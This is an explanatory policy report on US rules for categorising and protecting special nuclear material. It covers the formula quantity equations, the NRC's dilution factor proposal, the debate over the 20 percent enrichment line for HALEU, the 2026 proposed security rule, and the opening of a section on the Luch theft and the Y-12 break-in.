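A formula quantity is the amount of plutonium, uranium-233 or HEU that puts a holding in Category I. NRC's *Safeguard Categories of SNM* sets it at 2 kg of plutonium, 2 kg of uranium-233 or 5 kg of uranium-235 in HEU, the same as in the IAEA table. If a site has more than one of these materials, the operator combines them with an equation:

grams = uranium-235 in HEU + 2.5 × (uranium-233 + plutonium)

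A result of 5,000 or more is a formula quantity. The factor of 2.5 is the ratio between the limits for single materials, 5,000 g and 2,000 g, so each gram of plutonium counts as much toward the limit as 2.5 g of uranium-235.

Suppose a site has 1.5 kg of plutonium and 2 kg of uranium-235 in HEU. Each quantity alone is Category II, but the combined total is 2,000 + 2.5 × 1,500 = 5,750 g, which makes the site Category I. The IAEA's suggested formula gives the same category, while the Department of Energy's rules, which do not combine different elements, would put the site in Category II at most.

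If the result is below 5,000, the operator uses a second equation to check for Category II:

grams = uranium-235 in HEU + 2 × (uranium-233 + plutonium)

A total above 1,000 g is Category II. The factor is 2 because the single-material limits at this level are 1,000 g and 500 g. For example, 300 g of plutonium and 500 g of uranium-235 in HEU come to 1,100 g, which is Category II, although each would be Category III alone. The lower limit for Category III is 15 g for all three materials, so the operator simply adds the masses.

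The equations leave out uranium enriched to less than 20 percent, which has its own limits. A site with 9 kg of uranium-235 in HALEU and 900 g in HEU stays in Category III, although each holding is at 90 percent of its Category II limit.

### What the rules require

A site with Category I material must be able to defeat the NRC's design basis threat for theft. Under 10 CFR 73.46, it needs a large armed guard force and must keep the material in vaults or material access areas inside a protected area. Guards search people and packages leaving a material access area for hidden nuclear material. These rules apply to two fuel plants, BWX Technologies in Lynchburg, Virginia, and Nuclear Fuel Services in Erwin, Tennessee. According to the trade publication ExchangeMonitor, they make fuel for government reactors and dilute HEU into LEU for commercial ones.

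The rules for Categories II and III, in 10 CFR 73.67, are much lighter. The operator must make theft less likely and help recover missing material, but does not have to defeat a design basis threat. Category II material must stay in a controlled access area with an alarm or other monitoring. The operator screens people before giving them unescorted access, searches some of the vehicles and packages that leave, and has at least one watchman on every shift who can call for help. Category III material also needs a controlled access area and monitoring, but the response can come entirely from outside the site.

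The IAEA recommends considerably more protection for Category II material than 10 CFR 73.67 requires. In a set of NRC staff slides titled *Enhanced Security for Special Nuclear Material*, Reed (2022) acknowledged that the regulation does not fully match international guidance.

The published rules cover only part of what a site has to do. After September 2001 the NRC ordered fuel plants and other holders to add patrols, guards, barriers and alarms, and to work more closely with police. Two decades later it had not moved these orders into its regulations. Reed described the result as a patchwork of orders, letters and rules that outsiders cannot easily follow.

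The rules also have separate sections for some types of site. Power reactors rarely hold a formula quantity of fresh fuel, but they have protection similar to a Category I plant's because they could be sabotaged. Research reactors that use HEU can avoid Category I by keeping their fuel's radiation dose rate above 100 rem per hour at 3 feet, which is roughly the IAEA's limit.

Commercial shipments of Category I material stopped around 1986, when companies found it cheaper to send more shipments, each smaller than a formula quantity. The NRC therefore has to schedule HEU shipments so that those on the road at the same time do not add up to a formula quantity.

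### Where mass gives odd results

The staff made their main case for change in *Material Categorization and Future Fuel Cycle Facility Security-Related Rulemaking* (Borchardt, 2009), a paper to the Commission, the presidential appointees who head the agency and vote on its rules. Borchardt, the NRC's senior staff official, called the existing system easy to use but "overly conservative" for many materials.

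His simplest example compares more than 5 kg of HEU as metal with the same amount spread through a railcar of contaminated soil. Both are Category I, although a thief would have to take the whole railcar to get the HEU in the soil.

This problem arises at disposal sites for low-level waste. These sites bury more than 2 million cubic feet of waste a year, and tiny concentrations of nuclear material can add up to a formula quantity while the waste is still above ground. The NRC had therefore exempted some sites from its security requirements, provided that the material was evenly spread, stayed below a set concentration and had some minimum protection. Borchardt considered the limits safe, but conceded that the staff lacked a well-researched basis for judging the risk at those concentrations.

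Old spent fuel is a larger problem. A typical assembly from a pressurized water reactor, the most common type, contains 4 to 5 kg of plutonium, and a storage cask holds 21 to 37 assemblies, so one cask can contain 84 to 185 kg. Read strictly, the rules put this fuel in Category I once its radiation drops below the limit, as the IAEA table does. Operators with newer fuel can delay this by mixing old and new assemblies in the same cask, but a site whose reactor closed long ago has no newer fuel to add.

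#### The dispute at Catawba

The clearest public dispute was about mixed oxide (MOX) fuel, a blend of plutonium and uranium oxides. The Catawba power station in South Carolina tested a few MOX assemblies made in France, which contained enough plutonium by mass to count as Category I. At the licensing hearings, some participants argued that the fuel should therefore get Category I protection, while others thought a power station's normal security was enough.

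The NRC chose a compromise, which it later wrote into its reactor security rule. Borchardt thought MOX fuel belonged in Category II or III because the plutonium is dilute and a finished assembly weighs 500 to 600 kg. A lower category would also let commercial carriers move the fuel, since only Category I shipments are restricted to the Department of Energy's secure transport service.

#### Exemptions

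The NRC can grant an exemption in any of these cases, and at the time it received few enough requests to manage. Borchardt expected new kinds of plant to bring more requests than the staff could handle. Exemptions also take time to justify, and the reasons often involve classified information. Rivers and Bukharin (2013), in *Material Attractiveness and Categorization Activities at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, pointed out that the NRC was already using attractiveness to justify exemptions. Writing attractiveness into the rules would at least let the public comment on how the agency used it.

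### The dilution factor

Borchardt's paper included new category tables, but the NRC removed them from the public version. Public documents do give the system that the staff proposed in 2015. It kept the existing limits on mass and added a measure of concentration:

dilution factor = (uranium-235 + uranium-233 + plutonium) ÷ total weight of the material

The total includes everything a thief could not separate from the nuclear material by a simple mechanical operation. Horowitz (2025) explains in the Sandia National Laboratories report *Regulatory Considerations for Domestic Reprocessing Facility Physical Security* that an operation counts as simple if it needs no special tools and adds little time to the theft. A heavy steel drum around plutonium oxide therefore does not lower the factor, but cement mixed with the plutonium does.

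The proposed levels for solids are:

| Level | Uranium-235 | Uranium-233 and plutonium | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-dilute | 20 percent or more | 10 percent or more | Pure metal |
| Moderately dilute | 1 to under 20 percent | 1 to under 10 percent | Some research reactor fuels |
| Highly dilute | Under 1 percent | Under 1 percent | Processing waste with too little HEU to be worth recovering |

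Solutions are moderately dilute if they contain at least 1 gram but less than 25 grams of HEU, uranium-233 or plutonium per litre. The staff's earlier plan seems to have been more lenient on plutonium, since Borchardt described solid material with 1 to 20 percent plutonium by weight as low-grade.

The percentages are easy to confuse with enrichment, and Reed (2023), in *Status Update on SECY Option Paper for Enhanced Security*, reminded a research reactor conference that they refer to weight. Suppose a reactor has 40 kg of fresh fuel, made of aluminium and 6 kg of uranium enriched to 93 percent. The fuel contains 6 × 0.93 = 5.58 kg of uranium-235, so its dilution factor is 5.58 ÷ 40 = 14 percent. It is moderately dilute, although the uranium is highly enriched. If the same uranium were in 25 kg of fuel, the factor would be 22 percent and the fuel would be non-dilute.

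Both versions would still be Category I, because dilution did not change the category under the 2015 proposal. It changed the measures within the category. Horowitz compares the measures proposed for Category I material:

| | Non-dilute | Moderately dilute |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Defeat the design basis threat and prevent removal of the material | Detect a theft immediately and delay it enough for local police to recover the material promptly |
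| Armed staff | At least ten tactical responders, plus other armed officers | Armed guards, with no minimum number |
| Where the material is | Material access area, with a two-person rule | Vault-type room for storage |
| Alarm stations | Two on site | One on site and a second that can be elsewhere |
| Insiders | An insider risk analysis, and staff trained to report worrying behaviour | Checks on people before they get access |

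Another passage of the 2015 document gives the minimum number of responders as eight. The measures for moderately dilute Category I material were equivalent to those proposed for Category II, so in practice the material would have dropped one category.

#### A stricter rule for radiation

The same proposal would have tightened the exemption for radioactive material. The exemption's limit of 100 rem per hour has been in the rules since 1969. Borchardt traced it to a draft safety standard for controlling entry to areas with very high radiation, which the Atomic Energy Commission combined with "simplistic" assumptions about how a thief would behave. In 2009 the staff thought a limit ten times higher could be reasonable. By 2015 they had proposed 50 gray per hour at 1 metre, about fifty times the existing limit.

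The higher limit would have removed the exemption from much of the research reactor fuel that relied on it. Borchardt expected dilution to offset this, since fuel that lost credit for its radiation could gain credit for being dilute. The trade is sensible because dilution, unlike radiation, does not fade, and it gives a thief more weight to carry and more work to do, even one willing to accept a fatal dose.

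### Arguments for and against

NRC staff argued that the same material should have the same protection wherever it is. *Rulemaking Activities for Enhanced Security of Special Nuclear Material* (Harris and Rivers, 2016) described a rule that would require equal protection for the same material at fuel plants, research reactors and universities. Other government agencies and campaign groups had complained that similar material got different protection depending on whether the NRC or the Department of Energy regulated it.

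The staff also expected that taking dilution into account would give companies better incentives. Under the present rules, a company designing a reprocessing plant, which recovers plutonium and uranium from used fuel, would make the plant as small as possible to save on guards. If the rules gave credit for dilution, the company could keep more of the plutonium in dilute form and limit the strictest protection to a few rooms. Existing Category I plants could move some laboratories out of their material access areas.

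Licensees had similar reasons to support the change. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the US industry's trade association, wrote to the NRC in August 2009 asking for new rules by 2012, because companies planned to ship and use MOX fuel in 2013 and 2014. It also wanted small laboratories on a large site to have their own category. It considered the staff's plan to protect americium and neptunium like HEU important but less urgent. No licensee then held more than a kilogram of either.

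The participants who wanted Category I protection at Catawba took the simpler view that 2 kg of plutonium is a Category I quantity whatever it is mixed with. This goes too far for contaminated soil but is more persuasive for fuel, and the figure of merit studies by Bathke and colleagues at Los Alamos partly support it. Los Alamos also did part of the analysis that led the NRC to choose dilution. The two results are compatible because the figure of merit leaves out the work of making the material usable, while the dilution factor roughly indicates how much a thief would have to carry and process.

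The dilution factor is a very rough guide, however, because it is a ratio and does not measure weight. Borchardt's argument about MOX fuel relied partly on the weight of an assembly, but a 500 kg assembly and a small can of the pellets that go into it have the same factor. Two kilograms of plutonium at a concentration of 9 percent weigh about 22 kg in total, which would do little to prevent theft. A rule that also set a minimum weight for each item would fit the argument better.

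The change of objective is more important than the change in the number of guards. The operator has to stop the theft of non-dilute material, but for moderately dilute material it would only have to delay the thieves enough for the police to recover the material. This may be acceptable if the material takes a long time to turn into something usable, since the police would have that time to search. But it makes security depend on a local force that the NRC does not regulate, and on finding the thieves if they get away. The proposal partly addressed this by requiring armed guards on site and annual training with the police.

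The strongest argument for the dilution factor is that the NRC already gives credit for dilution, but does so without a rule, case by case and often in secret. A published cut-off of 10 percent is somewhat arbitrary, though anyone can read it and object to it.

### What happened to the proposal

The Commission was cautious from the start, telling the staff in February 2009 to wait until the Department of Energy had some experience with its own revised table. In July 2010 it approved part of Borchardt's plan but left reprocessing plants for a separate, lower-priority rule. The staff added dilution to a rulemaking begun in 2006 with the more modest aim of putting the post-2001 security orders into the regulations.

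NRC's *Enhanced Security of Special Nuclear Material* (2015) announced the regulatory basis, the document that explains the reasons for a rule before it is drafted. A year later the Commission suspended the work to consult other agencies. A working group with the Department of Energy and the FBI delivered a report in August 2017, but it is classified, so the public does not know whether those agencies objected to the dilution factor.

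In August 2018 the Commission restarted work on the rule, leaving out dilution. The new rule would only put the existing orders into the regulations, and staff soon found that some orders were too sensitive to publish. Companies complained that they would then have to follow both the orders and the new rules. The staff estimated that making the rule would cost $770,000 more than it was worth, since sites had already made the improvements. In October 2019 they recommended ending the work.

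NRC's *Enhanced Security of Special Nuclear Material*, a draft notice that the staff prepared that year, states that the agency "is discontinuing" the rulemaking. This is misleading, because the Commission never agreed to discontinue it. *Staff Requirements* (Vietti-Cook, 2021) records the Commission's decision of 4 August 2021 to reject the recommendation and ask for a full range of options. The cost estimate applied to the narrow rule of 2018, so it is not evidence that credit for dilution would be a poor investment.

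Several related efforts did end, which adds to the confusion. The NRC terminated a rule on accounting for nuclear material in 2019, ExchangeMonitor reported, and dropped its work on reprocessing plants in 2021 because companies seemed to have lost interest.

#### The options of 2022 and 2023

At a public meeting in April 2022, NRC (2022) staff presented four main options:

- Keep the present rules and continue to consider attractiveness case by case.
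- Resume the 2015 proposal, including the dilution factor and the higher radiation limit.
- Change only the rules for Category II, with separate requirements for moderately dilute material such as HALEU.
- Rewrite the rules for Categories I and II around performance, with tests that depend on dilution, and add a few fixed requirements for Category III.

Under the last option, a site with non-dilute Category I material would have to show that it could defeat the design basis threat. Sites with moderately dilute Category I material or non-dilute Category II material would plan for a separate, specified attacker. A site with moderately dilute Category II material would need only a tabletop exercise and an analysis of how long a theft and the response would take. This would combine category and dilution more smoothly than the 2015 list of measures.

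Two of the options also had versions that included spent fuel. The present rules would require Category I protection for transporting old spent fuel below the radiation limit, which the staff thought would be too strict.

The staff told the meeting that existing rules gave adequate protection for material already under licence, and Reed later wrote that most of the options would change little or nothing at existing sites. This weakens the case for urgency, but it also means that a company planning a new plant has the most to gain from a clear rule.

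By 2023 the list had grown to six topics, including americium and neptunium, spent fuel, and the radiation limit. The staff kept postponing the paper that would present the options to the Commission. It was due in October 2023, then in November, and the NRC's *Supplement to Fuel Cycle Program Integrated Schedule* (2025) still listed it as due later in 2025. The NRC's *Supplement to Fuel Cycle Program Integrated Schedule* (2026), published in May, no longer lists the rulemaking and records no decision on the options. It refers readers to the wholesale revision of the NRC's regulations, whose security proposals came out in June.

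### Reprocessing plants raise the question again

Companies developing new reactors may want to reprocess used fuel on the same site. Horowitz wrote his 2025 report because such a site would probably hold a formula quantity in normal operation, and the NRC has no settled rules for these sites. There would be enough plutonium to count as Category I if its radiation were below the limit, but the rules on accounting for Category I material exclude reprocessing plants.

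Horowitz suggests starting from the 2015 proposal, although the Commission never approved it. The product of reprocessing would probably not be radioactive enough to qualify for an exemption, so the operator would have to rely on dilution. If the product contained less than 20 percent uranium-235 and less than 10 percent plutonium by weight, the operator could argue for the measures for moderately dilute material.

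A site could also combine the two levels of protection. Its own response force would defend a vault of non-dilute material, while stronger barriers around a separate store of dilute material would give the police time to arrive. The operator would have to show through exercises and simulations that the guards and the police could work together under a single plan.

Dilution is less reassuring at a reprocessing plant than at a waste site, however, because the plant's purpose is to separate materials. The dilution factor doesn't account for nearby equipment. A regulator could address this by requiring strict controls on the separation process, even if the finished product qualified for lighter protection.

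Horowitz's main caveat is that dilute plutonium may be a poor target for a thief but still cause serious contamination if a saboteur disperses it. The 2015 proposal did not settle how to combine protection against theft and sabotage. He advises companies to ask the NRC which sabotage rules would apply, and in which parts of the site.

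## High-assay low-enriched uranium: a test of the 20 percent step

The 20 percent line mattered less when civilian users had only small amounts of uranium enriched to just below it, mostly in research reactors. Companies now want tonnes of HALEU for a new generation of power reactors, and most designers favour 19.75 percent enrichment. More uranium-235 almost always makes a reactor easier to design, but governments discourage the use of HEU, so designers keep enrichment just below 20 percent.

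### What a quarter of a percent changes

At exactly 20 percent enrichment, 25 kg of uranium contains 5 kg of uranium-235 and is Category I in the IAEA table. At 19.75 percent, the same 25 kg contains 4.94 kg and is Category III. A difference of about 60 g of uranium-235 can hardly matter to a thief, but under US rules the first batch needs a guard force that can defeat the design basis threat, while the second needs a monitored area with controlled access.

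The category drops by two because two limits change at 20 percent. Below that enrichment, there is no Category I, and Category II starts at 10 kg of uranium-235 instead of just over 1 kg. At 19.75 percent, it takes about 51 kg of uranium to reach Category II.

| Uranium | Enrichment | Uranium-235 | IAEA and NRC category | Department of Energy category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 kg | 20 percent | 5 kg | I | I, III or IV, depending on the form |
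| 25 kg | 19.75 percent | 4.94 kg | III | IV |
| 51 kg | 19.75 percent | 10.1 kg | II | IV |
| 1,000 kg | 19.75 percent | 197.5 kg | II | IV |
| 1,000 kg | 9.9 percent | 99 kg | III | IV |

A tonne of HALEU enriched to 19.75 percent contains nearly 40 times as much uranium-235 as the Category I limit for HEU, but it is only Category II because no amount of HALEU can be Category I. This mattered little for a research reactor with a few kilograms of fuel, but it matters much more for the reactors now being designed. Lyman (2025), in *Development of a Category I Quantity for High-Assay Low-Enriched Uranium*, put their needs at hundreds of kilograms to tens of tonnes.

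The word "HALEU" is also ambiguous. NRC's *Physical Security Requirements for Facilities with Category II Quantities*, an information sheet for companies, defines it as uranium enriched to between 5 and 20 percent, but only uranium enriched to at least 10 percent can be Category II. Lyman uses the word only for this upper range. Whether HALEU is "Category II material" therefore depends on both its enrichment and its amount.

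### One material, two US categories

The Department of Energy puts all uranium enriched below 20 percent at attractiveness level E, its lowest, so any amount of HALEU is Category IV. A tonne enriched to 19.75 percent is therefore two categories lower at a department site than at a company with an NRC licence. The department may protect it better than Category IV requires, since the same site often holds more dangerous material.

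The department's lower category for HALEU does not result from taking account of the material's form, which is the usual reason its categories are lower than the NRC's. Pure HALEU metal and a very dilute HALEU solution are both level E, although the metal would be far more useful to a thief. The department's five levels distinguish between forms of HEU in some detail but make no distinction below 20 percent enrichment.

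This mismatch matters in practice because the department is an important supplier of HALEU. Congress told it in 2020 to share the material with private companies, and the category rises when a licensee takes delivery. Some fuel plants may also pass from one system to the other. According to ANS, the NRC has proposed a quick route to a licence for plants in the department's Fuel Line Pilot Program that want to go commercial. Until then, plants that the department has authorized for non-commercial work would not need an NRC materials licence. When a plant gets its licence, the HALEU already on site could presumably go from Category IV to Category II.

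### The 2024 paper in *Science*

In June 2024, Kemp, Lyman (of the Union of Concerned Scientists) and three co-authors argued in *Science* that the 20 percent line is in the wrong place. They claimed that a large enough quantity of HALEU could be used in a nuclear weapon without further enrichment, and that a single power reactor might contain that much.

This contradicts the usual defence of the table. The Oak Ridge report of 1998 held that uranium between 10 and 20 percent would need further enrichment, which was beyond any non-state group. If that is right, a large stock of HALEU mainly raises concerns about governments, and moderate protection against thieves is enough. If Kemp and colleagues are right, the stock needs protection against thieves for the same reason that HEU does. Both sides agree that a weapon gets harder to make as enrichment falls, with no sudden physical change at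 20 percent. They disagree about where the difficulty becomes prohibitive, which the Oak Ridge report put at about 20 percent and Kemp and colleagues put well below that.

Outsiders can't easily settle this because much of the official work on the subject is classified. Kemp and colleagues used published data and a simple formula. Their request for a new official review suggests that they did not consider their calculation conclusive.

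#### How the line lost its mass limit

The history of the 20 percent line weakens the case for the line as it stands. In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission was deciding what fuel to export for foreign research reactors. It concluded that uranium enriched to less than 10 percent was not usable in weapons in any quantity, but that uranium enriched to between 10 and 20 percent could be if there was enough of it. It therefore allowed exports up to 20 percent, provided that the quantity stayed below a limit.

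The commission's later security rules for domestic users dropped the quantity condition and exempted all uranium enriched to less than 20 percent. In 1979 the NRC adopted 20 percent as the lower limit for weapons-usable uranium, although its rules put larger amounts of uranium enriched to between 10 and 20 percent in Category II.

Kemp and colleagues could not establish why the condition disappeared, because the details are still classified, but they suggested two likely reasons. HALEU was rare, and regulators thought it implausible that thieves would rob several research reactors at once to collect enough. The commission's industry advisers also expected future reactors to run on plutonium, which would have made HALEU a minor worry by comparison. Neither reason applies to an industry that wants tonnes of HALEU.

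#### What they recommended

Kemp and colleagues proposed an enrichment limit of 10 to 12 percent for power reactor fuel. They wanted "security-relevant quantities" of HALEU moved to Category I if companies kept using higher enrichments. They pointed out that Category II protection aims to detect a theft early, while Category I protection aims to prevent it.

They also wanted Congress to have the Department of Energy's National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) commission a review by experts from the weapons laboratories. An independent body with the necessary clearances would then check the result because, they argued, the department had a conflict of interest. It had announced up to $4 billion for two demonstration reactors that would use tonnes of HALEU, and Congress had provided about $3.4 billion more to produce reactor fuel, including HALEU.

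The two security proposals address different dangers. Much of the paper is about governments that could quickly turn a stock of reactor fuel to military use. Moving HALEU to Category I would not reduce that danger, because the guards at a plant holding it work for the country's government or under its laws. Safeguards and export policy have to address it instead. An enrichment cap would reduce the risk from both governments and thieves, so anyone worried mainly about more countries getting weapons should prefer the cap.

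The risk of theft alone is a strong reason to put HALEU in Category I, but not at the 5 kg limit used for HEU. A thief would need far more HALEU than HEU, and moving a large load takes equipment, time and probably a vehicle, which gives the guards a better chance. A Category I limit for HALEU should therefore be well above 5 kg of uranium-235. Kemp and colleagues did not give a limit, but Lyman took up the question the following year in his paper on a Category I quantity. Regulators could write an agreed figure into the table's empty Category I cell for uranium between 10 and 20 percent, and research reactors with small amounts of fuel would probably not be affected.

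Designers would also choose enrichments just below a lower line, as they have with the present one. If the line were at 12 percent, many would presumably choose 11.9. That would still be an improvement if uranium just under 12 percent is much harder to use in a weapon, but it would not remove the step.

#### The cost to reactor designers

Kemp and colleagues expected a limit of 10 to 12 percent to have "only modest economic consequences" for many reactor designs. They were less optimistic about the smallest reactors, some of which use neutrons so inefficiently that they cannot start up without HALEU. Under the limit, the owners of those reactors would have to pay for Category I protection or give up the design.

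A guard force would be a heavy burden for a reactor that serves a mine or a remote town. The Canadian estimate for five guard posts is about C$3.6 million a year, and a full Category I force would probably cost more. But if a reactor is profitable only when its owner does not have to protect the fuel properly, the public is bearing part of its cost.

### The replies

The American Nuclear Society (2024), a professional body with more than 10,000 members, sent *Science* an open letter in September 2024 raising concerns about the article. By then, many companies had built their plans around 19.75 percent enrichment. In 2018, the Nuclear Energy Institute had asked the government to make more than a hundred tons of HALEU available each year by the late 2020s.

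The official reply was more receptive. Jill Hruby, then head of the NNSA, responded in a letter to *Science* on 2 January 2025, also posted on the government's website (NNSA 2025). She said the agency was "finalizing plans" to commission a report on the proliferation risks of HALEU fuel from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. The quotation appears in *NNSA to ask for risk assessment of weapons usability* (2025), published by the International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), a group of arms control experts. Frank von Hippel, who co-founded the panel, was one of five people who wrote the *Science* paper.

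Hruby did not accept the paper's conclusion, but her letter did not rely on the 20 percent threshold alone. She listed reactor type, enrichment, quantity and fuel form as important factors. The IAEA table uses only enrichment and quantity, and for HALEU, amounts above 10 kg of uranium-235 do not raise the category further. A study of all four factors could support a higher category for some HALEU and a lower one for the rest.

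A 2023 National Academies report on new reactors and fuels had already recommended a study of this kind. Lyman was on the committee that wrote it, so it is not entirely independent support for his paper. In 2025 he still thought that nobody had adequately considered how moving to HALEU would affect the risks of terrorism and proliferation. When the NRC explained its new proposals for Category II in June 2026, it referred to studies done after September 2001 but cited no new assessment of HALEU, so it did not publicly answer the question Kemp and colleagues had raised.

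### The gap in the Category II rules

The NRC's security rules for Category II date from 1979. The proposed rule *Modernizing Security Requirements* (NRC, 2026) reports that studies after 2001 found vulnerabilities those rules did not address. The agency then ordered fuel plants with Category I and Category III material to add security measures.

The NRC issued no such orders for Category II. The only holders of Category II material at the time were research and test reactors, and in 2002 and 2003 the NRC dealt with them individually, through letters recording what each had agreed to do. This was sensible for a handful of small reactors, but it left the NRC without general post-2001 measures for Category II, which includes large HALEU fuel plants. As a result, a plant with ordinary power reactor fuel was formally subject to extra requirements that would not automatically apply to a new plant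 with tonnes of HALEU.

The NRC has been addressing the gap case by case, through licensing. In its guidance, it warns that a particular Category II site may need supplemental measures, and Kemp and colleagues quote a 2023 NRC statement that the agency might require them because of a "changing understanding of the risks" of HALEU. A company could therefore design a plant to the published rules and learn during licensing that it needed additional measures.

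### What the 2026 proposal would change

The proposal, which the NRC published on 26 June 2026, would not change any category threshold. It would revise the definitions of "physical barrier" and "contraband" in the physical protection rules and add one for "target set", the equipment and staff actions that an attacker would have to defeat to cause a release. HALEU enriched to between 10 and 20 percent would stay in Category II above the quantity limit, and 25 kg of uranium at 19.75 percent would stay in Category III.

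The change would be to the protection that Category II requires at a fixed site. It resembles one of the options that NRC staff presented in 2022.

#### Detection and delay

The present rules require "early" detection of unauthorized access and of the removal of material, while the proposed rules would require "prompt" detection. The NRC does not propose a definition of "prompt", so its meaning in practice will depend largely on the draft guidance issued with the rule and on what inspectors accept.

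The requirement for delay is probably more important. Operators would have to reduce the risk of "bulk theft", meaning the theft of a large amount at once, and delay thieves long enough for a response force to impede them and help recover the material. They would also have to place barriers with theft by vehicle in mind. These measures suit HALEU well because the main concern is the theft of a large amount. The NRC does not define "bulk theft" either, and it is unclear whether 51 kg of uranium would count.

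Even so, the aim would fall short of the one for Category I. An operator could comply even if thieves got away with the material, as long as the delay helped the police find them later. In its explanation, the NRC says that operators who adopt the new objective would analyse what they need "to prevent theft and diversion", but the rule itself refers to delaying, impeding and recovering. The IAEA already recommends that a Category II site be able to interrupt a theft in progress, so the change would bring the US rules closer to international practice without going beyond it.

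The detection and delay requirements also refer to an "external adversary". For employees, the proposal relies more on background checks, including fingerprints, an FBI criminal records check, and verification of identity, education and past jobs. Slow theft by an employee is less worrying with HALEU than with HEU because the thief would have to take much more material. Relying on hiring checks alone would still be a mistake, and the NRC's separate material accounting rules should help reveal missing fuel.

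#### Adjusting the measures at each site

Operators would have to analyse conditions at their site, combine several layers of protection, and put temporary measures in place when bad weather or a fault disables equipment. They could propose alternatives that meet the same objectives.

The NRC could also add or remove measures according to the risk at a particular site. This could partly make up for the missing Category I limit, since the NRC could require more of a plant with ten tonnes of HALEU than of one with 51 kg. It would also let the NRC consider how attractive the material is without adopting the dilution factor.

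But the Commission could also use this power to remove protection measures, and a company that disliked one could ask it to do so. The NRC already makes decisions about HALEU case by case, and the proposal would give that practice a firmer legal basis. It would also keep the practice's main weakness, which is that outsiders can't look up how well a given amount of HALEU will be protected.

#### Existing licensees

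Sites that comply with the present rules when the new ones take effect would count as compliant with the new ones and could keep their security programmes. The NRC says every current holder of Category II material already has an approved plan with site-specific measures that meet the new objectives. If so, the proposal would mainly write existing licence requirements into the rules, and the practical gain in security would come from new sites.

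The NRC mentions an exception elsewhere in the document. Some older power reactors may keep Category II or III material on site but outside the protected area. The revised rules would make clear that the theft requirements apply to this material, and some owners might have to improve their security. The NRC considers the change necessary for adequate protection, so it is prepared to impose it on existing plants.

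#### Radiation and dilution

For Category II and III material, the proposal keeps the exemption for fuel that gives off more than 1 gray per hour at 1 metre. Used HALEU fuel would therefore generally be exempt from the Category II theft rules while it remained that radioactive, and the new requirements would mostly apply to fresh fuel at fuel plants and reactors. In 2015, NRC staff had wanted to raise the exemption threshold about fiftyfold.

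### Fresh HALEU at a reactor

Power reactors licensed under Part 50 of the NRC's regulations are currently exempt from the Category II theft rules, but those licensed under Part 52 must follow both the theft rules and the reactor security rules. The proposal would exempt all power reactors from the theft rules for fuel inside a protected area that meets the reactor security rules. This makes sense at a conventional plant, where guards and barriers meant to stop sabotage will also stop most thieves.

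Some of the small reactors that are most likely to use HALEU could qualify for the proposed exemption from most of the reactor security rules. The Category II theft rules could then become their main requirement for physical barriers and a response to intruders.

The wording on theft would matter much more in that case than at a conventional plant. A reactor might present little danger to its neighbours because its fuel can withstand extreme heat, but have several tonnes of HALEU on site before it starts up. Its owner would have to detect thieves promptly and delay them, but would not necessarily need its own armed guards.

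The NRC also wants to give reactor builders more time to introduce the full programme of staff checks that applies to power reactors. The deadline would move from the arrival of fuel in the protected area to the first loading of fuel into the reactor. The NRC argues that the risk from fresh fuel begins to rise only at loading. This is convincing for sabotage, since fuel that has never been in a reactor contains little that could harm people nearby, but not for theft, because the fuel is easiest to steal while it is fresh and in storage. For HALEU, the new background checks for Category II should cover most of this gap.

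### Fewer exercises for Category I

The proposal would strengthen the rules for Category II but relax some for Category I. The number of security training exercises would fall from four a year to at most three. Each shift would take part in at least two response drills a year, one of them against a mock attack team. The site would still hold at least one full force-on-force exercise every year, but each shift would have to take part only once every three years.

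The NRC presents this as a way to reduce the burden on sites and bring their rules into line with those for power reactors. The annual exercise still meets the IAEA's recommendation for Category I. But a guard whose shift isn't chosen for it could go almost three years without a full exercise, and an attack could come during a shift that hasn't practised recently.

Several performance objectives, including the general one for Category I sites, would also require "reasonable assurance" of protection instead of "high assurance". The Commission decided in 2016 that the two terms mean the same thing in practice, so the change probably matters less than it appears to.

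### Reactions and status

UCS had a mixed response to the proposal. Lyman called the reactor provisions a return to "dangerous complacency" about terrorism. He worried most that owners could replace their own armed guards with local police, who have other duties and less training for a terrorist attack. Owners would need the Commission's approval before relying entirely on outside forces, which is a safeguard if the Commission is willing to refuse.

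UCS saw the stronger theft rules for HALEU as the "bright spot" and took them as a sign that the NRC now recognizes that the material is more dangerous than it used to assume. That reading is somewhat generous. In its explanation, the NRC mentions HALEU mostly as a fuel whose use it wants to enable, and gives the changed threat since 2001 as the reason for the new measures. Its press release on the proposal does not mention HALEU at all. The new rules also fall well short of the Category I protection that Lyman has called for.

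He also objected that the NRC had recently abolished its Office of Nuclear Security and Incident Response, set up after the attacks of 2001. This matters for HALEU because rules that depend on analysis of each site need experienced reviewers. A company's claim that it can delay a theft for long enough is much harder to check than whether a fence has the prescribed height.

Supporters of new reactors were more positive. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a US group that promotes advanced reactors, told the NRC that the flexible approach dealt responsibly with security without unnecessarily limiting the use of nuclear technology. McGuire, who published the group's comment, said it had recommended only one improvement. Companies planning to use HALEU have good reason to welcome the proposal, since it would clarify the requirements for a Category II plant and spare them the cost of Category I.

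The rule is not final. The public had until 27 July 2026 to comment, and the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026), which uses the NRC's own schedule, gave 12 January 2027 as the planned date for the final version. On 28 October, *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) reported that a different rule, on reactor designs already tested by other parts of the government, was the first major change to reactor regulations completed under the president's order.

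If the NRC keeps to its schedule and its proposed compliance timetable, sites will have until July 2027 to comply. The final text could still differ from the proposal, but a new threshold for HALEU is unlikely because the NRC did not ask the public about the 20 percent line. Its four specific questions covered vital areas, the objective for reactor security, drug testing and related rules, and whether new reactors should get the same relaxations as old ones.

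## Two security failures: the Luch theft of 1992 and the Y-12 break-in of 2012

In 1992 an engineer at a Russian research institute stole about 1.5 kg of HEU, and nobody at the institute noticed. Twenty years later, three protesters cut their way to the wall of a US building that stores HEU, at a site that planned to spend about $150 million on security that year. The two cases test different parts of physical protection, because the engineer was already allowed near the material, while the protesters had to get past fences, alarms and armed guards.

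### The thefts at Luch

The Luch Scientific Production Association is in Podolsk, an industrial town south of Moscow. Leonid Smirnov, a chemical engineer and longtime employee, began stealing HEU there in May 1992 and continued for about five months. Potter and Sokova (2002) describe this as the first theft in the former Soviet Union to matter for the spread of nuclear weapons, and report that the uranium was enriched to 90 percent.

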